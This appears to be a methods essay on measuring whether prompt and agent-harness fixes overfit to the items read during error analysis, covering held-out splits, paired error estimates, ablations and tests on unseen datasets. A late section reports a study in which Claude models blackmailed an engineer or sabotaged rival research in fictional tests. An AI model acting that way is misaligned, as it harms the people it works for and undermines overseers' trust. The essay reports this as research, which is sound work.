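Related items should also stay on the same side of the split. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice facts that are missing from AI-written clinical notes. Their 495 pairs of notes came from only 112 consultations, so they split by consultation. They set aside 47 consultations before running an automatic prompt optimiser on pairs from the other 65. For emails, the natural unit is the thread. If one email about the Hartwell contract lands in the read part and three replies to it land in the unread part, a rule about that contract will appear to generalise.

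Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much it matters whether the optimiser has read the test questions. Over two rounds, GPT-5 read errors and rewrote a prompt for deciding whether a statement offered in court counts as hearsay. When it had no access to the 64 test questions, the number answered correctly rose from 44 to 47. When it received those questions as feedback, the number reached 61, which is 14 more correct answers, or 22 percentage points. Each condition was run only once, but the difference is large.

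Ng allows the team to tune parameters and choose between versions on the Blackbox set. Once the team does so, the set is no longer held out, and its scores become slightly inflated. With 4,500 items and 20 equally good, independent versions at about 83% accuracy, the best score would be about 1 point too high.

### Comparing the gains

Ng describes the warning sign both as faster improvement and as a much better score on the Eyeball set than on the rest of the dev set. Comparing improvements is safer, because the Eyeball set can easily start 2 points above the rest by chance, before anyone has looked at it. For a system with 80% accuracy, the score on 500 random images has a standard error of 1.8 points.

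Let f be the share of items that the fixes turned from wrong to right, and b the share that they turned from right to wrong. The gain is f − b. Each item contributes +1, −1 or 0 to it, so the variance per item is

v = f + b − (f − b)²,

and the standard error of the gain on n items is √(v/n). If the read part has n₁ items and the unread part n₂, the gap between the two gains has a standard error of

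√(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂).

Suppose the fixes have these effects on Ng's two parts:

| | Read part (500 items) | Unread part (4,500 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 50 (10%) | 270 (6%) |
| Right to wrong | 10 (2%) | 135 (3%) |
| Gain | 8 points | 3 points |
| v | 0.1136 | 0.0891 |

The gap is 5 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so a 95% interval runs from about 2 to 8 points. The team can conclude that some of the 8-point gain, best estimated at 5 points, is specific to the items it read. The 3-point gain on the unread part is a better estimate of how much the fixes will help on new items from the same source.

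If each part had only 100 items, the same shares would give a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval from about −4 to 14. The team would then have no good evidence of overfitting, even though the fixes had overfitted just as much.

The calculation is paired, meaning it compares each item's result before and after the fixes. Treating the two scores on the read part as separate samples would raise the standard error of that gain from 1.5 points to 2.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired version where feasible, and a clustered version when questions come in related groups, such as emails in a thread. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes the extra precision as free, and uses the normal approximation only above about 100 items.

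A team can also work out in advance how many items it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g at the usual 5% level, each part needs about

n = 7.84 (v₁ + v₂)/g²

items. For a 5-point gap and the shares in the table, that is about 640 in each part. If the unread part has 4,500 items, about 380 read items are enough. A 2-point gap needs about 4,000 in each part at the same shares. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for comparisons between two models, and uses a target gap fixed beforehand when the aim is to plan a benchmark's size.

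Many published splits are far too small by this standard. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments, a new prompt for the hearsay task raised the score from 76% to 96% on 25 validation questions, but only from 35 to 36 correct on 49 test questions. The gains differ by 18 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 11, and the normal approximation is poor for 25 questions. Their pooled results are stronger evidence. Over 17 optimised prompts, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation questions, some of which the optimiser had seen, and 5.2 points on the test questions.

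### Re-running the old system and counting new failures

Some items change from wrong to right without any fix. The developer can estimate how many by running the unchanged system again on the same items and counting the changes in both directions. If 8 of the 500 emails the developer read change from wrong to right and 8 change from right to wrong, about 8 of the 50 apparent repairs are probably luck. This is the same regression to the mean that inflates results when only the failures are re-run.

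Mitra and Mahmud made this comparison on 42 test items that check whether a model follows instructions. Re-running an unchanged prompt changed one outcome, while editing a prompt changed ten, fixing six items and breaking four. The two runs started from different prompts, so the comparison is loose, but random variation can hardly explain all ten changes.

The control matters more for agents. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tuned harnesses for small models on travel-planning tasks. Before any experiment, they split 120 tasks into 48 for development and 72 held out. One harness's score had a standard deviation of 0.023 between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they averaged four runs of everything and treated differences below 0.035, just over two standard errors of the difference, as noise. After accepting an edit, they ran the new harness again and used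 the fresh score as the baseline for the next round, because the score that got the edit accepted was probably inflated by luck. Scores of the same harness also drifted by up to 0.05 between nights, so a developer who compares today's result with last week's can mistake drift for a gain.

In their results, the fixes passed the check on held-out tasks. A model with 4 billion parameters gained 0.143 on the development tasks and 0.133 on the held-out ones, and a model with 9 billion gained 0.056 and 0.119. Nothing here suggests that any of the gain was specific to the development tasks, although the noise threshold accounts only for variation between runs, not for chance in how the tasks were split.

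A control run can't detect overfitting by itself. A lookup table of memorised answers would give the same result on every run.

The net gain doesn't show how many items were newly broken, so it helps to count them separately. With GPT-4o-mini on 393 exam questions, Mitra and Mahmud's optimised prompts repaired 31 and broke 23, for a net gain of 8. In five of their nine combinations of model and benchmark, the number of items that changed was at least five times the net gain.

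The developer should look at this count on the unread part. In the read part, someone who notices that a rule has broken an email can keep adding exceptions until almost nothing is broken. Nobody has done this for the unread emails, so the 3% broken there is a better forecast for new emails than the 2% in the read part.

Some optimisers use such counts as feedback. *VERSE* (2026), which optimises agent harnesses, lists the validation tasks that the latest edit fixed or broke and whether each change held on a re-run, but withholds the tasks' content. Mitra and Mahmud compared giving their optimiser only the current failures and successes with also giving it the full text of the changed items. Over five runs in each condition, the extra feedback reduced the number of development items that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but test accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both conditions.

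### Swapping the halves

A developer with too few items to leave most of them unread can use each item in both roles. Take 1,000 emails and divide them at random into halves A and B. One analyst reads the errors in A and writes fixes. Another, who has not seen A, does the same with B. The team then scores the starting system and both fixed systems on both halves. Suppose the gains are as follows:

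| | Gain on A | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes written from A | 8 points | 3 points |
| Fixes written from B | 4 points | 7 points |

The fixes gain 7.5 points on average on the half they came from and 3.5 on the other, so about 4 points are specific to the items the team read. If one half is easier to improve, the difference cancels out, because each half serves once as the half the team reads and once as the half it doesn't. With repairs and breakages as common as in Ng's example above, the standard error of the 4-point estimate is at most about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 if the team reads one half and only scores the other.

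The test needs two analysts because someone who has read A will remember it while writing fixes from B. If they remember the Hartwell email, for example, those fixes will score too high on A. A single analyst can still do half of the test by reading A and scoring on B. Automatic optimisers can run the whole test because a language model can start on each half with an empty context.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), written for social scientists who use models to label text, argues that cross-validation loses its usual benefit for prompts. Cross-validation rotates the part of the data that is held out, but a finished prompt usually gives the same answers whichever part the researcher scores. Swapping the halves avoids this problem because the analysts write new fixes for each half, just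 as ordinary cross-validation trains a new model each time.

The result applies to this way of writing fixes and may not hold for the list the team ships, which will probably merge the two analysts' lists. Each analyst has also seen only half the errors. Comparing the two lists is still useful. If both analysts wrote the rule about payment reminders, the pattern is common in this source. If only one wrote the Hartwell rule, it deserves a closer look.

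### Removing fixes one at a time

A gap between gains does not reveal which fixes caused it. To find out, the developer takes the final system, removes one fix, scores it on both parts, puts the fix back and repeats this for the next one. For three of the email rules, the results might look like this:

| Rule removed | Loss on 500 read emails | Loss on 4,500 unread emails |
|---|---|---|
| Fake bank emails are spam | 6 emails (1.2 points) | 45 emails (1.0 points) |
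| Newsletters are spam | 8 emails (1.6 points) | 63 emails (1.4 points) |
| Emails about the Hartwell contract are urgent | 2 emails (0.4 points) | 0 emails |

The Hartwell rule did not help on the unread emails. If it had been as useful there as in the read part, removing it would have left about 18 fewer emails handled correctly. Even a useful rule normally helps less on unread emails, since the developer wrote it in response to emails in the read part, but a drop from 18 to 0 is too large to explain this way.

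A similar check takes less work because it needs no labels. The developer runs the system with and without the rule on a few thousand unlabelled emails and counts how often the output changes. If the rule changes the output for 2 of the 500 emails the developer has read and for none of 5,000 others, it is probably specific to those 2 emails.

The test can mislead when two fixes overlap. If either of two rules is enough to catch fake bank emails, removing one does not lower the score, and the developer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Adding each rule alone to the starting system, as well as removing it from the final one, exposes most such cases. Detecting small effects also takes many runs when the system is an agent. Tian and colleagues found that removing the parts of their harnesses that enforced rules, such as a check before the agent could finish, mostly changed scores by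 less than the noise. The parts that gave the agent new abilities, such as a record of its progress, a file of lessons and new tools, accounted for the gain.

A developer who drops rules because of their results on the unread items has used those items to select the rules, so the final score needs to come from another held-out set.

### Inspecting the fixes

A developer can look for overfitting without using any test items by reading the fixes. For each name, quoted string and number in a rule, the developer can ask whether it follows from the task or only from the particular items someone read during error analysis.

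Part of this can be automated. *Vestrum* (2026), a method for optimising agent harnesses, searches each proposed change for names, symbols, file paths and constants that belong to one task, then has a language model review it. It allows procedures that apply whenever certain terms appear in a request, but not answers from development tasks. Mitra and Mahmud checked whether their 19 final prompts shared any eight consecutive words with the benchmark items. Sixteen shared none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a pattern of true/false answers.

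Such a search misses paraphrases, so Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 not to reuse a scenario under new names, giving the example of turning "Linda and her editors" into "Sarah and her colleagues". They did not check whether GPT-5 followed this instruction.

Numbers are harder to judge than names, since a fitted threshold can look like ordinary advice:

- In *BayesPO* (2026), an optimiser worked from six examples of a task called Membership. Its prompt included a length limit that probably suited those six, and accuracy on the full test fell from 81% to 49%.
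- Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, gave an optimiser sums in base 8 without telling it the base. It inferred that one should add as usual and then add 2 if both numbers are below 50, or 22 otherwise. This is correct for 14 + 15, which is 31 in base 8. It is wrong for 12 + 13, which is 25 in base 8 because no digit carries.

Anyone who knows how addition works can see that the number 50 doesn't belong in the rule, but an inspector without that knowledge might accept it.

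A rule can pass every search for text copied from the benchmark and still suit only that benchmark. For example, RELAI-VCL's harness has a step that looks for a checking script, although Wang and colleagues at RELAI reported that its prompt contained no task names or expected answers. *HarnessCompass* (2026) goes further than such a search and restricts both what an edit may express and where in the harness it may go. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied those restrictions to questions about US Treasury documents. The optimised harness scored 64.0% on 76 held-out questions, and the starting harness scored 68.0%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that general-looking edits are useful.

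Inspection is least reliable at detecting overfitting to a prompt's wording, as the two planning prompts that scored 80% and 30% showed. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* passes on a suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the prompt and to report the paraphrase's score too. If the gain disappears, it depended on the exact words. The rules may still be fitted to particular items even if the gain remains, because a paraphrase of the Hartwell rule is still about the Hartwell contract.

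### Grouping errors before writing fixes

Developers can also avoid writing narrow fixes in the first place. Many prompt optimisers read a handful of errors, edit the prompt and move on to the next handful, which risks fitting each edit to a few examples. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026), in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, collect all the errors first:

1. Run the starting prompt several times on the development problems and save every failed attempt.
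2. Let a language model find where each attempt went wrong and group the mistakes into categories.
3. Drop every category that occurs in only one problem, however many times that problem failed.
4. Keep the categories with the most failures and write advice for each.

This resembles Ng's spreadsheet but adds an explicit rule against one-off causes. Step 3 would discard the Hartwell rule if only one email had prompted it. With GPT-4.1 mini on six benchmarks, its average test accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 66.1% for a plain prompt to reason step by step and 67.7% for the optimiser GEPA, which used 2.8 times as many tokens. The methods differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to step 3.

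Grouping doesn't remove the need for inspection. The prompt that Singh and colleagues print for competition mathematics includes a general warning against calculation errors, illustrated with a triangle problem whose answer is 378, not 16. The problem presumably came from the 90 that the optimiser worked on. This is harmless on the 30 test problems from another year, but it would give away an answer if somebody scored the prompt on the original 90 again.

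### Freezing the list before the final score

All these checks lose their value if the developer keeps editing after seeing the held-out score. Fang and colleagues organise the work into three stages, each with its own share of the labelled data:

- **Explore (10–20%).** Read errors freely, revise the prompt, and end with a fixed set of candidate prompts.
- **Select (40–60%).** Score all the candidates on the same items and pick the best, with no further edits.
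- **Evaluate (20–30%).** Score the chosen prompt on items that played no part in the first two stages, and report that score.

They also advise researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement with the gold labels their study needs, so they know when to stop refining. In their own example, which used 10 student conversations, the first prompt had an agreement of 0.222 with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reading the disagreements and revising the prompt eventually raised it to 0.894. A score reached this way belongs to the Explore stage and is weak evidence of how well the prompt would do on other conversations.

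These proportions suit large datasets better than small ones. With 1,000 labelled emails, 90% accuracy and a 15% share for exploration, the developer has 150 emails to read and only about 15 errors, fewer than the 20 that Ng considers enough for a rough sense of the causes. If 250 emails remain for the last stage and the true gain is 3 points, the standard error is about 1.9 points and the confidence interval includes zero. The team could read more emails and use the final score mainly to rule out a serious loss.

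When new items keep arriving, a team can set a cutoff date and test on items that arrive after it. *VERSE* drew its training and validation tasks from a benchmark's monthly releases up to February 2026 and tested on the March 2026 release. The email team could freeze its list of rules on the last day of a month, have the same people label the next month's emails, and score the old and new systems once on those emails.

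### What the unread items share with the read ones

The newsletter rule matches one team's convention, but it passes all of these tests. It raises the score as much on unread emails as on read ones, both analysts would probably write it, removing it lowers the score on both parts, and it contains no suspicious name or number. The same people labelled both parts by the same rules, so the difference between the gains on the two parts measures only item-specific gain. In the earlier example of dataset A, half of the gain on unread items came from matching A's conventions.

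Held-out data from the same source can also fail to expose accidental features of a benchmark, like the answer option in LiveMath that was correct in every split. To measure how much inflation this can hide, Zhu and colleagues built 320 artificial bookkeeping tasks with planted shortcuts and ran HarnessEvolve, an existing optimiser that already used held-out validation. On 208 tasks that they kept sealed until the harness was final, it gained 11.7 points over the starting harness. When they removed the shortcuts and left the questions and answers unchanged, the gain fell to 3.0 points, which could be due to chance.

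Their remedy is to change how the benchmark presents its tasks, for example the order of fields in a tool's output, and check whether the gain over the starting harness remains. A developer can do this with the same held-out items. This test can detect a dependence on file layout or formatting, but not on the annotators' conventions, because the gold labels stay the same.

*TextReg* (2026) warns that a tuned prompt may keep doing well on held-out items from its source while getting worse on related tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised harness whose prompt template allowed several labels separated by semicolons. This suits LawBench, where one case can involve several criminal charges, but the harness also used the template for Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank that each have exactly one label. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States",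 it gave two labels, one for ordering a card and one for country support, when the gold label was country support alone. More held-out cases from LawBench would not have exposed the problem, because several labels are acceptable there.

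## Testing on an unseen dataset with different annotation conventions

An unseen dataset, which other people built and which played no part in the fixes, can expose faults like the double labels on Banking77. The argument for testing on one that follows different labelling rules has four steps:

1. The gain on the set the developer read mixes transferable, convention-specific and item-specific parts.
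2. Held-out items from the same source remove the item-specific part but keep the convention-specific part.
3. A dataset labelled under other rules gives no credit for matching the first set's conventions.
4. Any gain that survives there is therefore better evidence of transferable gain.

The newsletter rule shows why held-out items are not enough. The unseen dataset has to be independent of the first one, and its annotation rules have to differ on the cases that the fixes affect.

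A gain that survives on independent data with different rules is hard to explain unless the fixes transfer. If the gain disappears, the result is much less conclusive, because the fixes may have encoded conventions, they may be useful but clash with the new labels, or the system may have had little room left to improve. In the invented example of sets A and B, the transferable gain was 3 points, but the score on B rose by only 1 point because A's rules lowered it by 2.

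### Whether the dataset is independent

A dataset with a new name can share most of its content with the old one. *SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) describes a text-to-SQL system made up of several language-model agents. The system scored 91.59% on Spider, 90.16% on Spider-Realistic and 82.01% on Spider-SYN. All three test sets come from Spider's development set of 1,034 questions. Spider-Realistic has 508 questions that no longer name the database columns, and Spider-SYN replaces words in the questions with synonyms.

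These variants test wording well, and the drop of almost 10 points on Spider-SYN suggests that wording matters to this system. But they are not independent datasets, so a rule that matched the habits of Spider's annotators, such as when to write DISTINCT, would help on all three. Chaturvedi and colleagues decided against BIRD because of its many annotation errors. That is a fair reason, given what Jin and Zhu found there, but it left them without a test set labelled by people other than Spider's annotators.

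The scores have a second problem, which changing the dataset would not solve. According to the paper's method section, the system runs each query, compares the result with the gold answer, and starts a correction loop if the two differ. A figure caption gives another trigger, a query that fails to run. But 94% to 99% of the system's queries ran without error, so a loop that repaired only broken queries could add about 6 points at most. On a sample of 100 questions, removing the loop lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. The loop therefore probably did use the gold answers, which means the system retried only the questions it got wrong. It could not do this for real users, whose questions come without gold answers.

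*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that about two fifths reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Reused material is more likely to be in a model's training data. Prior knowledge can also enter through the model that writes the fixes, as Ding and colleagues suspect happened with ALFWorld. It is safer to test on a dataset published after the training data for every model involved was collected, and safer still to test on a private one.

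An unseen dataset with the same annotation rules can reward fixes that only work under those rules. For example, a fix that drops "Mr." from names would score well on both MUC-6 and CoNLL-2003, because both leave titles out of names. The developer can check for this by reading the new dataset's guidelines, without looking at its items, and noting whether each fix follows them, contradicts them or isn't covered by them. If a fix follows them, the new dataset can't show whether its gain would carry over to other conventions.

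### When the new labels hide a useful fix

A fix can improve a system without raising its score on a dataset labelled under different conventions, as with the rule about "Dr." under the MUC-6 guidelines. CoNLL-2003 labels "Permian" as miscellaneous because its guidelines put adjectives derived from names in that category. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, labelled it as a location, which counted as an error. A fix that taught a system to find such words and label them as places would not raise its score on CoNLL-2003.

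Differences in annotation conventions can have a large effect on results on an unseen dataset. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (Porada, Olteanu and colleagues, 2023) studies coreference resolution, the task of finding expressions that refer to the same thing. Its datasets define the task differently. In "he is the teacher", PreCo's annotators link "he" to "the teacher", while OntoNotes annotators don't. PreCo's annotators also link two general mentions of "trees", which OntoNotes annotators usually leave unlinked.

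Porada and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each dataset. The OntoNotes model scored 80.9 on OntoNotes and 64.5 on PreCo, where the PreCo model scored 77.1. The gap was much wider on the types of expression that the two datasets treat differently:

| Type of expression in PreCo | Model trained on OntoNotes (F1) | Model trained on PreCo (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| General nouns ("trees … trees") | 12.0 | 70.5 |
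| "He is the teacher" | 0.8 | 63.7 |
| Nouns used as modifiers ("Taiwan authorities") | 5.0 | 77.1 |
| One expression inside another ("he himself") | 11.6 | 55.9 |

These types account for up to 34% of the expressions that PreCo's annotators marked. A score of 0.8 on "he is the teacher" is not evidence that the model misunderstands the sentence, because such pairs are unlinked in its training data.

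Different annotation conventions don't explain every drop in score. Another dataset, OntoGUM, was made by using fixed rules to convert an existing collection of labelled text to the OntoNotes guidelines. The OntoNotes model scored 66.7 on OntoGUM, 14 points below its score on OntoNotes, although the two datasets are meant to follow the same definition. Different kinds of text probably explain part of this drop. Porada and colleagues also found that the conversion had removed some links that the model correctly predicted. An unexplained drop on a new dataset is therefore not good evidence of either overfitting or different conventions.

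### Gains from different starting points

A system that starts with a high score has few failures left to fix, so the same changes can look much more effective on one dataset than on another just because the starting scores differ.

IFEval uses 25 instruction templates to test whether a model obeys instructions that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a newer benchmark, IFBench, from 58 new templates. At the time, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's instructions.

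That may be true, but the gap alone is weak evidence for it, because the new instructions were chosen partly for their difficulty. One of them requires two statements for every question. The same doubt applied to the new ImageNet photographs.

Their training experiments provide better evidence because they include scores before and after a change. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on IFEval's templates and on 29 new ones that don't appear in IFBench:

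| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 11.1 points | 59% |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 19.1 points | 26% |

The model gained more points on the unseen instructions, but the share of its failures that it fixed was more than twice as large on IFEval. Neither measure is always right, so a developer should report the scores before and after on each dataset so that readers can calculate both.

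Varying the training data gave a clearer sign of overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues started with the 29 new templates and added 5 to 25 of IFEval's own. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they added. Part of the IFEval gain was therefore specific to IFEval's templates.

On a third test, AlpacaEval 2, which rates general chat answers, the trained model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues note that their trained models tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, for instance when a user asks for a recipe in which no word appears twice. Neither instruction benchmark could have shown this, because both check only the constraints.

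### Fixes moved to other datasets

*Elicitation or Expansion?* contains the closest published test of the whole argument. It optimised one harness for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on three datasets at once: Symptom2Disease (naming a disease from its symptoms), LawBench (naming the criminal charges in a case) and USPTO (naming the ingredients of a chemical reaction). It then moved the harness, with its code unchanged, to FiNER (labels for numbers in financial reports), GoEmotions (labels for emotions) and Banking77. Both the starting harness and the optimised one received 200 labelled examples from each new dataset.

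The table gives the optimised harness's advantage over the starting harness in percentage points. The researchers ran each harness 64 times per question, and the last two columns count a question as solved if any of 4 or any of 64 attempts succeeded.

| Dataset | Use | One attempt | Any of 4 | Any of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | Optimisation | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| LawBench | Optimisation | +25.1 | +15.4 | +3.0 |
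| USPTO | Optimisation | +3.4 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| FiNER | Unseen | Small gain | −2.7 | −6.0 |
| GoEmotions | Unseen | Small gain | −3.9 | −8.0 |
| Banking77 | Unseen | No gain | −10.4 | −11.3 |

All the scores come from test questions that the optimiser had not read, so the first three rows already exclude item-specific gain. For a bank that classifies each message once, the first column matters most, and little of the gain carried over there. The other two columns matter if somebody can check several answers and pick the right one. A harness that varies its answers benefits more from extra attempts, so some of the losses in those columns may only mean that the optimised harness is more consistent.

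The harness's code helps to explain the loss on Banking77. The harness chooses a prompt template based on the number and average length of the labels in the examples, and datasets with at least 30 short labels get the template that allows several answers. Every example from Banking77 had one label, but the harness still sometimes gave two. Some of these double labels are defensible, so part of the loss comes from a difference in annotation conventions.

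The unseen datasets also differ from the first three in subject and difficulty, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labelling rules.

In *TransHarness*, Xia and colleagues improved a coding agent's harness using data from one benchmark and tested it on another. They ran the agent three times on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems, and gave the 300 records to four optimisers. They froze each resulting harness and ran it on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, which come from entirely different software projects. With the starting harness, the model they used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 73.2% of the DeepSWE tasks.

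| Optimiser | Failures repaired (% of runs) | Successes broken (% of runs) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the tasks from SWE-bench Pro. On DeepSWE, all four optimisers repaired similar numbers of failures and differed mostly in how many successes they broke. None of the net changes is conclusive by itself. With 339 pairs of runs, the standard error for Meta-Harness is about 3 points, and the 95% interval for TransHarness runs from −2.4 to 8.8. TransHarness has stronger evidence across the whole study, where it gained in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

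At certain moments in a run, such as when the agent is about to finish, TransHarness advises it to check its work against the current task's requirements. When Xia and colleagues kept the timing but replaced this advice with a fixed correction, the success rate fell from 76.4% to 65.5%, well below that of the starting harness. This suggests that fixes that specify what to check transfer better than fixes that specify the answer.

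DeepSWE differs from SWE-bench Pro in its projects and types of work. Nobody relabelled the same tasks under new rules, so this experiment also can't measure a clash of conventions. *BenchIE^FL* changed only the rules, but it was meant to be a better benchmark, not a test of anyone's fixes. Scoring fixes developed on one labelling against a different labelling of the same texts would test the argument more directly than any of these.

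### Training on cases like the test

A similar pattern appears in work on the behaviour of AI models. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged a rival's research in fictional tests that gave them a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave like this.

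The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios like those in the test and trained the model on answers in which it behaved well. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the model's ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these answers reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behaviour on a separate set of automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

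Kutasov and colleagues then tried a dataset that looked different from the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the test as one trained on the largest set of test-like scenarios, which was 28 times larger, and it did better on the audits. The test scores did not show this difference, which is a strong argument for a second evaluation that developers have not trained towards.

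There are no annotation conventions here, so the parallel is limited. The developers used scores on the fictional dilemmas to compare many versions of the training data, which made the dilemmas a development set. The audits were closer to an unseen dataset, although Anthropic built them too. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that training on cases like the test can make the test less useful for detecting bad behaviour without making the behaviour much rarer elsewhere.

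### Separating a clash of conventions from overfitting

A developer can reduce most of the ambiguity in a flat result by designing the comparison well. The first step is to score both the old and new systems on held-out items from the first source and on the unseen dataset. The new system's score on the unseen dataset means little without the old system's score for comparison, as with the low scores on IFBench. The developer should calculate each gain from paired results and count repaired and broken items separately.

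The next step is to give both systems the new dataset's written guidelines and test them again, so that neither is scored on rules it hasn't been given. Guidelines can make a large difference. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, tested language models on marking diseases and other terms in medical abstracts. On the NCBI Disease dataset, GPT-5's F1 was 0.46 with a short prompt and 0.73 when the prompt included the annotators' guidelines. On BC5CDR, the guidelines raised it only from 0.80 to 0.85. NCBI Disease requires a choice between four categories, including one for disease names that modify another noun, and a model is unlikely to infer the annotators' distinctions without the guidelines.

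Kim and colleagues also had the models refine the guidelines by studying their errors on 10 documents. This raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03 on 100 other documents from the same source. Most of the improvement came from rules that the dataset's makers had already written.

Giving a model the guidelines doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), models received the same instructions as the human annotators and still marked 30% to 90% more names on some of the datasets. On one English set, people marked 682 names and a GPT model marked 1,262. Old fixes can also contradict the new guidelines, for example if the prompt still says that newsletters are spam and the guidelines call them normal. The developer can score the new system with and without the contradicted rules to see how much they lower the score.

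Scoring the items on which the two conventions agree separately from the disputed ones is more direct. In the invented example, suppose dataset B has 500 items, of which 50 are disputed:

| Items in B | Number | Net change after the fixes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions agree | 450 | +15 | 3.3 points |
| Conventions differ | 50 | −10 | −20 points |
| All | 500 | +5 | 1 point |

The total of 1 point hides both a real improvement and a conflict between annotation rules. The developer has to use the two sets of guidelines to sort the items before seeing any results, because a subset chosen afterward can be misleading. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports that a new prompt for matching product listings, which the researchers had checked on 67 earlier failures and 50 other cases, lowered F1 from 0.948 to 0.914 on all 2,194 pairs.

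Porada and colleagues warn that it is not always clear which items belong to the shared part. A score on the shared part also leaves out any improvement on disputed items. For example, the system may now find a name it used to miss but mark the title differently from the dataset's annotations.

Relabelling avoids both difficulties but takes some work. The developer takes a random sample from B and has someone who can't see either system's answers label it under A's rules. In the example, the fixes gain 1 point on B's own labels and would gain about 6 on the relabelled sample, because the labels now follow the same rules as the fixes. If the gain stayed near 1 point, B's texts would be the cause of the small gain. If the fixes change the outcome on about 9% of items, a sample of 300 gives a standard error of about 1.7 points on the gain.

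Relabelling also tests the quality of B. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) judged random samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. They found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. In another benchmark, the correct answer to a question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic version used the word for the bird. If the fixes don't improve scores on a dataset with errors like these, that is not evidence against them.

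### Choosing datasets in advance

A developer can also pick an unseen dataset because it gives a flattering result. Suppose someone tries five datasets of 300 items each, and the fixes have no real effect on any of them. With a standard error of 1.7 points, the best of the five will show a gain of about 2 points on average. There is a 12% chance that at least one will show a gain that passes the usual significance test.

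Annotation conventions can also inflate a system's score. Porada and colleagues compared two coreference models, both trained on OntoNotes, on five other datasets. LinkAppend scored higher on four of them, but LingMess scored higher on LitBank, by 65.5 to 64.3. LitBank's annotators mark only certain kinds of expression, and LingMess's narrow lead may come from its tendency to mark fewer expressions. Testing only on LitBank would have wrongly suggested that LingMess was the better model.

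Naming the datasets before scoring any of them, and reporting the results on every one, guards against selective reporting. *Elicitation or Expansion?* reports all three of its unseen datasets. If it had reported only the single-attempt results on FiNER and GoEmotions, the harness would have appeared to transfer.

An unseen dataset can serve as a test only until somebody reads its errors. If the researchers had responded to the Banking77 failure by changing the template, Banking77 would have become a development set, and they would have needed another dataset to test the repaired harness. A developer who wants to know why the gain disappeared should finish all the planned scoring before reading the errors.

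### What each pattern of results means

In this table, "flat" means the confidence interval is narrow and close to zero. An interval from −5 to 5 points is consistent with every row.

| Set that was read | Held-out items, same source | Unseen dataset | Most likely meaning | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Flat | Item-specific gain or luck | Remove the fixes one at a time |
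| Up | Up | Up | Mostly transferable gain | Confirm that the datasets share no items, sources or conventions |
| Up | Up | Flat | Convention-specific gain, or a useful gain that the new labels or a high starting score hide | Compare starting scores; score agreed and disputed items separately |
| Up | Up | Down | The fixes impose the first set's rules, or break things in the new texts | Relabel a sample under the first set's rules |
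| Up | Flat | Up | The fixes address a problem that is more common in the unseen dataset, or the result is luck | Test on another unseen dataset |
| Up | Down | Down | The fixes do more harm than good outside the items that prompted them | Count the broken items and return to the old system |

The size of the gain on the unseen dataset matters as well as its direction. If the fixes gain 6 points on the benchmark's held-out items and 3 on the unseen dataset, the 3 points are good evidence that some of the improvement transfers. The other 3 may depend on the benchmark's annotation conventions, or they may be real improvements that are marked wrong under the unseen dataset's labels.

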